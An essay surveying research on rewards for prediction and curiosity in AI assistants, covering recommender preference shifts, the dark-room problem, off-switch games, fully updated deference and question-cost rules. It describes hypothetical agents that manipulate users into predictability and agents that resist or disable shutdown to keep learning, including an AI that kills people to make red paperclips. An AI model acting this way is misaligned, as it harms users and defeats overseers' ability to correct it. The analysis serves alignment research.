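The agent's horizon, meaning how far ahead its rewards count, also has to be long enough for it to recover the loss from changing e. Suppose changing e lowers the agent's reward once, by 10, and the change lasts. If the learning agent receives 1.5 per bit, raising e from 5% to 20% brings it an extra 0.65 a day, so it recovers the loss in 16 days. If the prediction agent loses 1.5 per bit of surprise, lowering e from 5% to zero brings it an extra 0.43 a day, so it recovers the loss in 24 days. An agent whose reward covered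 only a single conversation would have no reason to make either change.

Limiting an agent's horizon is harder than it sounds. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested programs that could make their own future tasks easier. In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable at the next step. A program could therefore give up some accuracy now to predict more accurately later.

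Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never did this. They often did when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still adjusted only to reduce its immediate error, but the copying favoured learners that had happened to make their later tasks easier. In another test, a standard method called Q-learning, with no weight on future rewards and no copying, still mostly chose the action whose reward came only later in three of five runs.

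A company could create the same pressure through ordinary product testing. If it tried several versions of an assistant for a month and kept the one that predicted users best, it would be selecting for success over a month, even if it had trained each version on single conversations.

An agent rewarded only for satisfying people can still have an incentive to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure at +100. If the system maximizes his satisfaction as he feels it at each step, exposing him raises its total reward whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under weak conditions, a long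 enough horizon always creates incentives of this kind, and that shortening the horizon can create different ones.

### The dark room

Neuroscience has a well-developed theory of prediction-seeking, the *free-energy principle*, associated with Karl Friston. It holds that living things survive by avoiding surprise. Free energy is a quantity that surprise can never exceed, so an organism that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low. Critics ask why animals don't then find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is a debate about this *dark-room problem* between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

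An assistant rewarded for accurate prediction can do well by avoiding anything hard to predict, like an agent that stays in a dark room to avoid surprise. If it can choose its questions, it can ask only those whose answers it already knows, such as whether the user's name is still the same. If it can choose whether to ask at all, it can stop asking. Either would make it useless. If it has to predict what the user does, it can make her life more predictable, which could harm her.

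Friston replies to the critics that surprise depends on what an organism expects. An organism's sensations, s, have low entropy, H(s), in a dark room, but the principle concerns H(s | m), the average surprise given the organism's model of the world, m. An animal that expects light, food and company will find an empty dark room very surprising and will leave. Only animals that have evolved to live in places like caves will stay.

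Thornton objects that this reply makes the principle compatible with almost any behaviour. He imagines robots filming a football match when a pink elephant appears. One robot expects images to consist of coloured blobs, so it isn't surprised and does nothing. Another expects images to be full of texture, so it wanders off and films a tartan flag. A third understands football, so it is astonished and flees. All of them are minimizing surprise. Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot whose model best fits its surroundings, and he accepts that the principle is partly a tautology, as he thinks natural selection is.

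An assistant's model comes from its designer and training data, and nothing guarantees that it suits the person using the assistant. *The Problems with Prediction* describes the dark-room problem as a group of related concerns, including whether the theory can specify which surroundings an organism will seek instead of the dark room. The corresponding question for an assistant is what sort of person best fits its model, because it would gain from turning its user into that sort of person.

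An assistant that expects people to change can still have a reason to discourage change. Suppose its model gives the lunch user a 5% chance of changing her mind each day. A day without a change then causes 0.07 bits of surprise, and a day with one causes 4.3 bits. If she changes her mind as often as the model predicts, the assistant's surprise averages 0.29 bits a day. If she never does, it averages 0.07 bits. The assistant can therefore lower its average surprise by keeping her the same, because on any particular day the model gives no change a higher probability than change. The mechanism in Friston's reply would prevent this only if the model treated a long run of identical lunches as improbable.

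### Agents that seek the familiar

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) rewards software agents for minimizing surprise. Each agent keeps a running model of the states it has seen in the current episode. When it enters a state s, it receives a reward of log p(s), where p(s) is the probability its model gives to s, so familiar states bring more reward.

This would make an agent idle in a quiet world, but Berseth and colleagues chose worlds that become disorderly on their own. In Tetris, falling blocks fill the board unless the player clears them. The agent got no reward for clearing rows, but it learned to play almost perfectly because an orderly board stayed familiar. Other agents learned to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom and to stop a simulated human body from sliding off a cliff. Agents rewarded for novelty did badly in the same worlds, stacking the blocks in ever more varied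 patterns and making the body jump off the cliff.

Seeking predictability can therefore be useful where most surprises are harmful. But some surprises in a person's life are things she has chosen, such as a new hobby, and a reward for predictability would penalize the agent for these in the same way as for harmful ones.

The agents also accepted more surprise in the short term to reduce it later. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the exit doors led to a room that the enemies couldn't enter, but the doors moved between episodes. The agent learned to search for them even though searching was less predictable than staying put. An assistant might similarly put up with a user's objections for a week while moving her to a fixed menu.

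In another experiment, Berseth and colleagues loaded the agent's model with an image of the Tetris board they wanted, such as a checkerboard pattern, before play began. The agent then arranged the blocks to resemble the image, so the model, which had been a record of what was familiar, now served as a goal. If an assistant's model of a new user started from the average of previous users, the same reward would push the assistant to make her more like them.

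*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added a surprise-minimizing reward to an agent in a simulated energy system. Transactive control steers energy demand, usually through prices. When the added reward had a small weight of about 0.12, energy use became more regular than with the ordinary reward alone. This task is closer to regulating people's behaviour than Tetris is, but it was still a simulation.

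### What recommender systems do to their users

Recommender systems, which choose what to show people on social media and shopping sites, are the best-known case of software that might make people more predictable. In *Human Compatible*, Russell repeats his claim that they do. He says they do it by changing users' preferences, and adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, calls this "a pretty bold and surprising claim" and asks what supports it.

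The claim is true of a real system only if recommendations can change what people want, some of the resulting preferences make clicks easier to predict, and the system has learned to exploit this. The evidence for each condition is different.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site whose recommender learned to predict which kind of article each user would click. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users left if they disliked what they saw. The recommender could therefore improve its accuracy by changing users' interests or by driving away those who were hard to predict. With population-based training, its accuracy rose faster, but users' interests shifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Usually only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps.

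The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Below that accuracy, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues point out that they built the effect of articles on interests into the simulation, so it can't show that real articles have this effect. The simulation does show that changing the training method can increase the shift while the stated goal remains the same.

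Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from the changes it had made. This largely worked in their simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that planned for long-term engagement with one that considered only the next click. The simulated users all began with similar preferences and tended to adopt whichever preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. The long-term recommender moved nearly all of them to the same small range of preferences. The short-term one pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly. Users shown a random feed drifted in the opposite direction.

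The long-term recommender's choices were worth more than the short-term one's by users' preferences at the time (an average total of 7.49 against 5.71), but less by the preferences users had started with (−0.08 against 1.99). A company that measured only current engagement would have preferred the long-term recommender.

This simulation doesn't test whether predictability attracts recommenders in practice. Carroll and colleagues deliberately made users choose less randomly in two regions of preference, which made those regions more rewarding for the recommender. They acknowledge that they chose a setting where the recommender would act on this incentive, and that not all real settings are like this.

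Studies of people support only part of Russell's claim. Carroll and colleagues cite research in which changing the content people were shown altered their moods, beliefs and preferences, and Krueger and colleagues cite a finding that people who have seen a false news story once are more likely to believe it later. Recommendations can therefore influence people, but changing what someone wants doesn't necessarily make them more predictable, and a recommender may influence people without having learned to use that influence. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

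A rise in a recommender's accuracy doesn't by itself show that its users have changed, because the system might have learned more about them or unpredictable users might have left. A field experiment could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning people to different feeds, following those who leave, and occasionally showing everyone the same randomly chosen items. If the people with the long-term recommender became more consistent in their choices among those items, and the others didn't, that would be good evidence for Russell's claim.

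Among language models, the nearest result is the "controlling behavior" of Wan and colleagues' teachers, whose students were also simulated.

### Whether the two drives cancel out

Since one drive favours change and the other favours sameness, a designer might try to combine them. Later work on the free-energy principle does this with *expected free energy*, a score for plans in which lower is better. In its usual form it is

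average surprise relative to what the agent prefers − expected information gain.

The theory expresses an agent's preferences as probabilities, so the agent expects to see the outcomes it prefers. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* argues that adding preferences this way "elegantly solves the dark-room problem". The table applies this idea to the lunch user, with an assistant that prefers the user to change their mind on 5% of days.

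| How often she changes her mind | Average surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 5% of days | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 20% of days | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

The assistant now gains from getting her to change her mind on 5% of days, the rate the designer chose, instead of from stopping her changes altogether. This means unsettling a user who never changes her mind and steadying one who changes it on 20% of days.

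*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar result for agents in general. They argue that minimizing surprise alone can lead to trivial behaviour, that seeking information prevents this, and that the agent then settles wherever its observations match its model. They recommend flexible models, which fit a wider range of situations. They report no experiments, but the lunch example supports the recommendation. If the assistant's preferred pattern adapted to each user, its average surprise would equal its information gain whatever that user's rate of change. The two terms would always cancel, which would remove the pressure on her but have the same effect as leaving both out.

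The cancellation also requires equal weights on the same quantity. Suppose the designer instead gives the assistant 1 for each correct prediction and 0.5 for each bit it learns. If e is below 50%, its average daily reward is

(1 − e) + 0.5 × H(e).

This comes to 1.00 if she never changes her mind, 1.09 at 5%, 1.16 at 20%, and 1.00 again at 50%. The maximum is at exactly 20%. In general, with λ for each correct prediction and β for each bit, the maximum is at

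e = 1 / (1 + 2^(λ/β)).

Halving the reward per bit to 0.25 moves it to about 6%. A designer who adjusted these weights to improve the assistant's performance would also be choosing, perhaps unknowingly, how often its users should change their minds.

Mixing the two rewards weakens the pressure. With only the reward of 0.5 per bit, an assistant that lost 10 by raising e from 5% to 20% would recover the loss in 46 days. With the prediction reward added, recovery would take 148 days. That could be long enough to remove the incentive from an assistant with a short horizon, but not from one that people keep for years.

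The drives for novelty and predictability can also help each other. Berseth and colleagues found that their agent didn't explore enough to reach the safe room in the maze, where events were more predictable, until they added a bonus for novelty. A novelty bonus also improved the way a simulated body walked on a treadmill. An assistant with both drives might use its curiosity to discover how to keep a particular user from changing, and then do so.

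A reward that mixes surprise and predictability doesn't necessarily give an agent a liking for people. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) tested a curiosity reward that was highest when a confident prediction turned out to be wrong. Two simulated agents moved around a circle where they could meet each other or a stationary object. Curiosity alone didn't make them prefer each other's company. Rewards for imitating and influencing each other did, but a reward for influence explicitly rewards an agent for changing what the other does. Fernando and colleagues also point out that two agents rewarded only for behaving alike could both get the maximum reward by doing nothing, which is a two-agent version of the dark-room problem.

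No mixture of these drives determines *which* preference a person ends up with. A designer could try to protect a person's original preferences by judging everything the assistant does by them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn that this can cause "reward lock-in". If a user is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and so keep him one. A reward for prediction would have much the same effect. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences count when they change, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the agent often does nothing.

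A more direct approach is to penalize the assistant for moving people away from how they would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper approximates this by penalizing departures from how users would have changed under a random feed, and from their original preferences. With these penalties, the long-term recommender's choices scored 5.28 by users' current preferences, down from 7.49, and 6.21 by their original ones, up from −0.08. The random-feed comparison leaves room for people to change, whereas a reward for prediction discourages change. It also doesn't reward the system for unsettling them. But it still requires a good estimate of how a person would have changed without the assistant, and few people would otherwise be using a random feed.

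## The case for valuing inquiry in itself

There are reasons to give an assistant an information bonus, even though the bonus can keep it asking questions whose answers nobody needs and can reward it for unsettling the people it serves. Some of these reasons concern training, others concern agents that ask too little or stop listening, and one is that people may like being asked.

### Learning to ask in the first place

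A bonus is most useful early in training, before an assistant has learned to use the answers it gets. In the ticket example, the user has a 0.7 chance of preferring the train. If the assistant buys a train ticket whatever she says, its bookings are worth 7 on average whether or not it asks. Asking subtracts 1, so training discourages it. If the assistant acted on her answer a fraction f of the time, asking would add 3f to the average value of the booking, which is more than the 1 lost by asking only if f is above one third. But an assistant that has stopped asking gets no practice in acting on answers, so it keeps buying everyone a train ticket.

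Wan and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a model trained on many kinds of user tends to settle on whatever suits the largest group and then has little reason to explore what anyone else wants. In their fitness task, only five of each client's 20 attributes affected the right recommendation, so a coach without a bonus had to use a single score at the end to work out which questions mattered. In their teaching task, after about 10,000 training steps, a teacher with a bonus for changes in accuracy began asking about the student's learning style in its first turn. The teacher without a bonus never learned to ask, and found out only when students volunteered the information.

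In *MAXINFORL*, Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024) found more evidence in simulated robots. They gave agents tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, and penalized large movements. Earlier work had found that agents that explore at random often respond to even a small penalty by not moving at all, much as the ticket assistant responds to the cost of a question by not asking. A standard algorithm that explores at random struggled, while an agent with a bonus for information did best. These agents were learning about physics rather than people, so the result supports only the claim about training.

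The best reply is that a bonus needed for training can be removed when training ends. Two of the baseline agents in Sukhija and colleagues' experiments first pursued only an exploration reward, then only the task. On the tasks with a movement penalty, they outperformed two agents that added the rewards together, although the researchers had tuned the length of the exploration phase by hand. One of the agents that combined the rewards adjusted the weight on its bonus automatically, but the weight soon fell to zero and the agent stopped exploring too early.

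A designer could instead use a policy-neutral bonus, such as potential-based shaping with the full bonus subtracted at the end of the conversation. This is safer but less powerful. An assistant still totals 6 if it asks and ignores the answer, and 7 if it never asks. The bonus can reward a good question earlier, but it can't make asking worthwhile before the assistant has learned to use the answer.

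A temporary bonus can do that. The user's answer carries 0.88 bit, so a bonus of 1.2 per bit is more than enough to make asking worthwhile. But the ten irrelevant questions become worthwhile at 1 per bit, so the assistant may also learn a habit of asking those, which the designer later has to train out.

### When an agent underestimates an answer

An agent that asks only when an answer is worth the trouble can misjudge what the answer is worth. When the ticket assistant was 95% sure that the user wanted the train, her answer was worth 0.5 and the trouble of asking was 1, so it had no reason to ask. But if she will make ten more trips like this one, and the assistant would otherwise buy a train ticket every time, her answer is worth 5.5.

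A designer could correct this by having the assistant count the later trips, or by adding a bonus, which would again have to be above about 1.75 per bit. The table compares the two corrections when the assistant can also ask the ten irrelevant questions. It shows how much better or worse off the user is than if the assistant had asked nothing.

| Assistant | Questions asked | If she makes eleven trips | If she makes only one |
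|---|---|---|---|
| Counts one trip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counts eleven trips | 1 | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| Counts one trip, with a bonus of 1.8 per bit | 11 | −5.5 | −10.5 |

If a designer overestimates how often a user travels, the user has to answer one unnecessary question about travel. A bonus for learning about her preferences makes her answer ten unnecessary questions, even if the designer was right that the assistant undervalued the eleventh. The case for a bonus is stronger when nobody can predict the assistant's later tasks, because the designer then has no list of decisions to expand. Even then, the designer could limit the bonus to subjects that are likely to matter.

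A bonus helps even less if the agent is overconfident, because overconfidence lowers both the value it places on the answer and the bonus it expects. Suppose the evidence supports 70% confidence in the train but the assistant is 99% sure. It values her answer at 0.1 instead of 3 and expects to gain only 0.08 bit instead of 0.88, so the bonus would have to exceed 11 per bit before the assistant asked. If its model leaves out the possibility that she would rather fly, it expects to learn nothing, and no bonus for information gain will make it ask.

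In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives reasons why an agent might refuse even free evidence. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent should have some doubt that it will update as Good's theorem requires. Neth argues that any such doubt can make it rational to refuse free evidence in some situations. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may also refuse, because evidence is sometimes misleading.

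A large enough bonus for hearing an answer would stop the agent from refusing to hear it, but wouldn't address the reason it refused. If the agent is right that it might misinterpret the answer, the bonus won't make it interpret the answer any better. If the agent is wrong, the designer should correct its estimate of its own reliability.

### Whether a curious agent keeps listening

An agent that asks questions only to make better decisions stops consulting people once it thinks it knows enough. If it is wrong, people may then be unable to correct it. An agent that valued learning about people's preferences for its own sake might seem more likely to keep listening.

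*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies when an agent has reason to let a person overrule it. A robot has a plan that is worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human always judges correctly, she stops the plan only when U is negative. Waiting for her decision is therefore never worse than acting, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

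Robbie's question about the expensive hotel is an example of this game, and letting Harriet decide raised the average value from 10 to 18. Neth changes the range of possible values to −10 to +90, so that Robbie is 90% sure she wants the room. Letting Harriet decide then raises the average only from 40 to 40.5. If Robbie were certain, it would gain nothing by waiting, and any delay would be a reason to go ahead without asking.

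People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(override).

A robot that is unsure whether a plan is good for someone can gain by letting her decide. The gain depends on how uncertain the robot is and on how well her decisions track what is good for her, measured by how quickly she becomes more likely to allow the plan as its value rises. Deferring also carries an expected loss, because she may override the robot, reversing what it would have done. If she is fallible, the gain shrinks to nothing as the robot becomes certain, while the loss generally doesn't. A robot with a bonus for learning about her preferences learns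 faster, so it may stop deferring sooner than one without.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an agent could resist being switched off even while it is uncertain. Suppose its programmers reach for the switch, and it concludes that its current goal must be wrong. Two other candidates remain, equally likely, and it has several options:

- It can pursue a compromise between the two candidates, which is worth 50 whichever is right.
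- It can let people switch it off and pursue the right goal themselves, which is worth 60.
- It can avoid the switch, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal far more effectively than they could, which is worth 100.

The options are Arbital's, but the numbers are invented. Early work on the off switch compared options like the first two, and that comparison favours letting people switch the agent off. The last option is better still by the agent's standards. The agent can foresee this, so the prospect of learning later gives it a reason to resist being switched off now.

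If one of the candidates is what people really want, the outcome may be good for them. The danger is that none of the candidates is. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. When people try to switch it off, it asks them what the colour is. They say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

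The same post reports an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell replied that a method for learning preferences is real progress, just as an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. He also said the agent would let people switch it off. Yudkowsky agreed that learning preferences is progress over writing them down by hand, but argued that if the method leads to the wrong goal, the agent still does better to "extract all the tangled info from the humans" and then pursue that goal. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether designers can give the agent a set of possibilities that includes what people actually want.

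An information bonus doesn't solve this problem, because it rewards an agent for learning what people want, not for letting their decision stand. Suppose there is a 2% chance that Harriet's reply about the hotel doesn't reflect what she wants, because Robbie misheard her or she didn't mean it. With the range of −10 to +90, a "no" makes Robbie about 84% sure that she doesn't want the room. Booking it still has an expected value of about 2.8, because the room is worth 45 on average if the "no" was an error and −5 if it wasn't. Robbie therefore books the room whatever she says, so without a bonus it has no reason to ask. Her reply carries about 0.38 bit of information, so a large enough bonus makes Robbie ask. It then correctly concludes that she probably doesn't want the room, but still books it.

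The bonus also disappears when it is most needed. Once an agent is certain about fixed preferences, it expects to learn nothing more, so it has neither an instrumental nor a terminal reason to listen. Until then, the bonus gives it another reason to avoid the off switch, because being switched off would end its learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from them, and then decide whether to act. The bonus would give the robot more reason to do this, because it rewards the learning itself.

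The best remaining argument for valuing inquiry in itself here is that continued study might reveal a mistake or a change in someone's preferences. But if the agent would act on that discovery, the discovery also has instrumental value, and an agent that allowed for its own errors would look for it without an extra reward for inquiry.

Keeping the agent uncertain has its own problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty strengthens its reason to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many possible actions. Convincing the agent that it can never learn what people want doesn't work either. As Arbital points out, it would then learn nothing from their attempts to switch it off, and would pursue the average of the goals it still considers possible.

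A more direct approach is to change what the agent prefers about being switched off. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time, and proves that, under further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely it is to run for a longer or shorter time when it chooses what to do. It argues that this would keep the agent useful while letting people shut it down. The proposal doesn't require the agent to stay uncertain about what people want or to be curious about them.

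### Wanting to be asked

People may want an assistant to consult them even when it could have guessed correctly. Someone who would have chosen the train may still resent that the assistant bought the ticket without asking. Wan and colleagues suggest that encouraging users to share their ideas can make an open-ended conversation more enjoyable, although they didn't measure enjoyment.

An agent can treat a user's wish to be consulted as one more preference to satisfy. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that a user wants the train. Asking her adds 0.5 by improving the booking and 2 because she likes being consulted about her travel, and it subtracts 1 for the question itself. The total is positive, so the assistant asks without any bonus for learning. Another user would rather be left alone, so asking her subtracts a further 2 instead of adding 2, and the assistant buys her ticket without asking.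 A bonus for learning would push it towards questioning both users, and a bonus above about 8.7 per bit would outweigh the second user's wish for quiet.

The number of bits an answer provides is also a poor measure of how much respect the question shows. A surgeon who is 99% sure that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask. The patient's answer provides only 0.08 bit on average, so an information bonus would be about twelve times larger for asking whether he prefers tea or coffee, if both were equally likely. Asking also shows little respect if the answer makes no difference. Harriet would have good reason to be angrier with a robot that asked her about the hotel and then ignored her answer than with one that never asked.

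Some would object that a person's right to decide isn't just another preference for the agent to weigh. A patient's consent matters even if he doesn't enjoy giving it. This objection supports a rule that the agent must get permission before taking certain actions and must accept a refusal. Under such a rule, a patient could refuse an operation without explaining why, even though his explanation might be very informative.

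## Question costs, question budgets and stopping rules

A permission rule makes an agent ask before it takes certain actions, but it doesn't limit the agent's other questions. A designer can limit those by penalizing the agent for each query, by giving it a rule for when to stop, or by setting a *query budget*, a fixed limit on how many queries it may make or how much attention it may use. None of these removes an information bonus, so an agent with one will still look for whatever learning these limits allow.

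### A rule for when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues gave their robot, which learned by asking people to choose between trajectories, a simple stopping rule. Each question Q has a cost c(Q), and the robot looks for the question with the highest score,

I(θ; y) − c(Q),

which is its information gain minus its cost. If even the best score is negative, the robot stops. The proof that stopping is then optimal takes four steps:

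1. Suppose the robot asks several more questions anyway. The total information is what the first answer provides, plus what the second adds to the first, plus what the third adds to both, and so on.
2. On average, a question adds no more after other answers than it would if the robot asked it now, because the answers may overlap.
3. The total information minus the total cost therefore can't exceed the sum of the questions' present scores.
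4. No present score is higher than the best one, which is negative. The sum is therefore negative too, whereas stopping scores zero.

The second step holds only on average. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that a user prefers the train to the plane, and the user answers wrongly 10% of the time. Asking her once yields 0.21 bit. If she says "train", asking again would yield only 0.03 bit, but if she says "plane", the assistant is at 50–50 and asking again would yield 0.53 bit. On average, the second question yields 0.12 bit, less than the first, as the proof requires.

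An assistant that waits for each answer can take advantage of this variation. If each question costs 0.22 bit, the first scores −0.01, so under the rule the assistant stops. But a plan to ask once, and again only if she says "plane", gains 0.05 bit on average after costs. The proof doesn't cover this plan because it compares stopping only with lists of questions fixed in advance. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) repeats the theorem but drops an earlier guarantee about choosing questions one at a time, because information gain is "only submodular, but not adaptive submodular", meaning that later gains shrink on average but not after every possible answer.

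### Subtracting minutes from bits

The larger difficulty with the rule is that it compares quantities in different units. Information gain is in bits, while the cost may stand for the time an answer takes, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. The designer has to decide how many bits a minute is worth. At one bit per minute, a ten-second question has a cost of 0.17 bit, and the robot will ask about almost anything. At ten bits per minute, the same question has a cost of 1.67 bits, and the robot will never ask a yes/no question, because the answer can't carry more than one bit.

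Bıyık and colleagues set the cost of a question from simulations, without measuring anyone's time. For each of 100 simulated users, they found the cost at which the robot would have stopped just as its learning levelled off. They then tested the average of these costs on 100 other simulated users, and in all four environments the rule stopped at close to the best possible total of information minus cost. This supports the rule as a way to maximize that total, but the total doesn't measure whether people would have found the last few questions worth answering.

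However question costs are converted into bits, this rule never favors relevant questions over irrelevant ones. The ticket question yields 0.88 bit, and each of the ten irrelevant questions yields 1 bit. If every question costs less than 0.88 bit, the assistant asks all eleven. If the cost is between 0.88 and 1 bit, it asks the ten irrelevant questions but not the one about the ticket. Above 1 bit, it asks nothing. The robot in the experiments avoided this problem only because all its questions were about how it should move.

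Charging an agent that also has a task reward works better, but there may be no charge that stops the trivial questions without also stopping the useful ones. With a bonus of 1.5 per bit, the ticket question brings the assistant 4.32 before any charge, and a question about tea brings 1.5. A charge of 2 per question would stop the tea question and leave the ticket question worth asking. But if the assistant can also ask which of sixteen cuisines the user likes best, and considers them equally likely, the answer carries 4 bits and brings 6. Any charge per question high enough to stop the cuisine question would also stop the ticket question. A charge of 1.5 per bit would solve the problem, but only by cancelling the bonus.

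### Doing nothing, asking or acting

An older approach measures the cost of a question in the same units as the results of the agent's actions. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and helped her schedule appointments. When she opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted her calendar. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar with its best guess filled in. One of the paper's twelve principles is that a system should use dialogue to resolve important uncertainties while considering the cost of "potentially bothering a user needlessly".

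Horvitz gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The values below are invented for a case in which asking always leads to the right action but lowers the outcome's value by 0.1.

| | She wants the calendar | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open it | 1 | 0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If p is the probability that she wants the calendar, opening it is worth 0.2 + 0.8p on average, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6p. If the program can't ask, it should open the calendar when p is above 57%. If it can ask, it should do nothing below 17%, ask between 17% and 87.5%, and open the calendar above 87.5%. If asking lowered the result by 0.3, the program should ask only between 50% and 62.5%. If asking lowered it by more than about 0.34, the program would never ask.

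Under this rule, asking a question about tea scores lower than not asking. An information bonus would make the program ask in more cases. With a bonus of 0.3 per bit, the program would interrupt a user even when it was 95% sure that she didn't want the calendar.

### Several agents and one person

A single program can treat the cost of a question as fixed, but when several agents share one person, answering one agent also delays answers to the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026), which cites Horvitz's work, models this situation. Each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time that a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, it can search existing records for the information, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also submit a question at any point and keep searching or working until the person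 replies. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

The model charges for delay, for each search, for interrupting the person and for her time in answering, all in the same units. Learning has no value of its own. Each failed search makes the next less promising, because it becomes more likely that the records don't contain the answer. If p is the initial probability that they do, and α is the chance that one search finds an answer that is there, the chance of success after k failures is

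q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

When p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, this falls from 30% for the first search to 21% after one failure and 4% after four.

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other work left needs only two thresholds, both numbers of failed searches. One tells it when to ask. The other tells it when to stop searching while it waits for a reply. Searching during the wait is worthwhile as long as

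q(k) × (η + w/a) > c,

where η is the cost of the person's answer, w is the cost of one period's delay, a is the chance that she is available, and c is the cost of a search. In their example, the agent gives up searching after five failures if it has already asked. When it asks depends on the cost of interrupting her. It asks immediately if that cost is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after six if it is 60.

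An agent with other work to do can have reason to ask sooner, since it loses less by waiting for a reply than by searching for the answer itself. In one case, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent is given an extra unit of work, even though the agent behaves optimally both times. A designer therefore can't judge whether an agent respects people's time just by counting its questions.

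A designer also can't give each question a fixed priority. Wang and colleagues give an example with an urgent task A, whose answer is probably in the records, and a less urgent task B, whose answer probably isn't. With only A and B, the person should answer A first, which gives an expected total cost of 6.10, compared with 6.14 for answering B first. If a third task, C, arrives that only she can resolve, she should answer B first, because the search for A's answer will probably succeed in the meantime and leave her free for C. The expected total cost is then 7.36, compared with 7.65 for answering A first. Nothing about A or B has changed, so no score computed from each task alone can give the right order in both cases.

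One method estimates the cost of a question from the delay it causes, by solving every pair of tasks exactly and adding up the results. On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its costs averaged 0.07% above the optimum. They were 18% lower than when agents always asked, starting with the most urgent task; 31% lower than when agents asked in random order; and 29% lower than when each agent searched once before asking.

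Most of that saving comes from weighing the costs at all. A simpler method that weighed them without coordinating the agents, treating each as if it had the person to itself, had an average cost only 1.2% above the optimum. Coordination mattered more when there were more tasks, and with 48 tasks it saved 12% compared with the simpler method. It also saved an average of 11% in a test where language models handled four purchases at a time, the person was rarely available and searching was expensive. However, that test used only ten sets of purchases, the saving varied widely between them, and a script played the person.

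### The effort of judging a proposal

Many assistants learn what people want by proposing something, such as a change to a document, and seeing whether they accept it. Counting questions misses these queries, although a long proposal can take more effort to check than a question takes to answer. In Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, a simulated user accepts a proposal with probability

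σ(κ × (gain − ρd²)),

where σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The gain is how much better she would find the result, d is how far the proposal departs from what she has now, ρ is how strongly that distance puts her off, and κ is how decisively she responds. A larger change therefore has to be much better before she is likely to accept it.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, under broad conditions, the proposals that reveal most about ρ are ones she will probably reject. In their illustration, where the gain equals the distance, ρ is 0.5 and κ is 1, she is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at distance 2. The most informative proposal is at a distance of about 3, where she accepts only 17% of the time. An agent with a bonus for learning how much change she can tolerate would have reason to keep showing her such proposals.

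Some rejected proposals are worth making. In a simulation where proposals were hard to judge, an assistant that planned two steps ahead brought 51.5% of users to the result they wanted, compared with 21.5% for one that planned only one step ahead. When proposals were easier to judge, planning the second step didn't help. The two-step assistant had no information bonus, so it tested users only to find better proposals for them. But its reward depended only on how much the user valued the final result, so the effort a user spent on a rejected proposal didn't reduce the reward unless it left too few steps to reach a good one.

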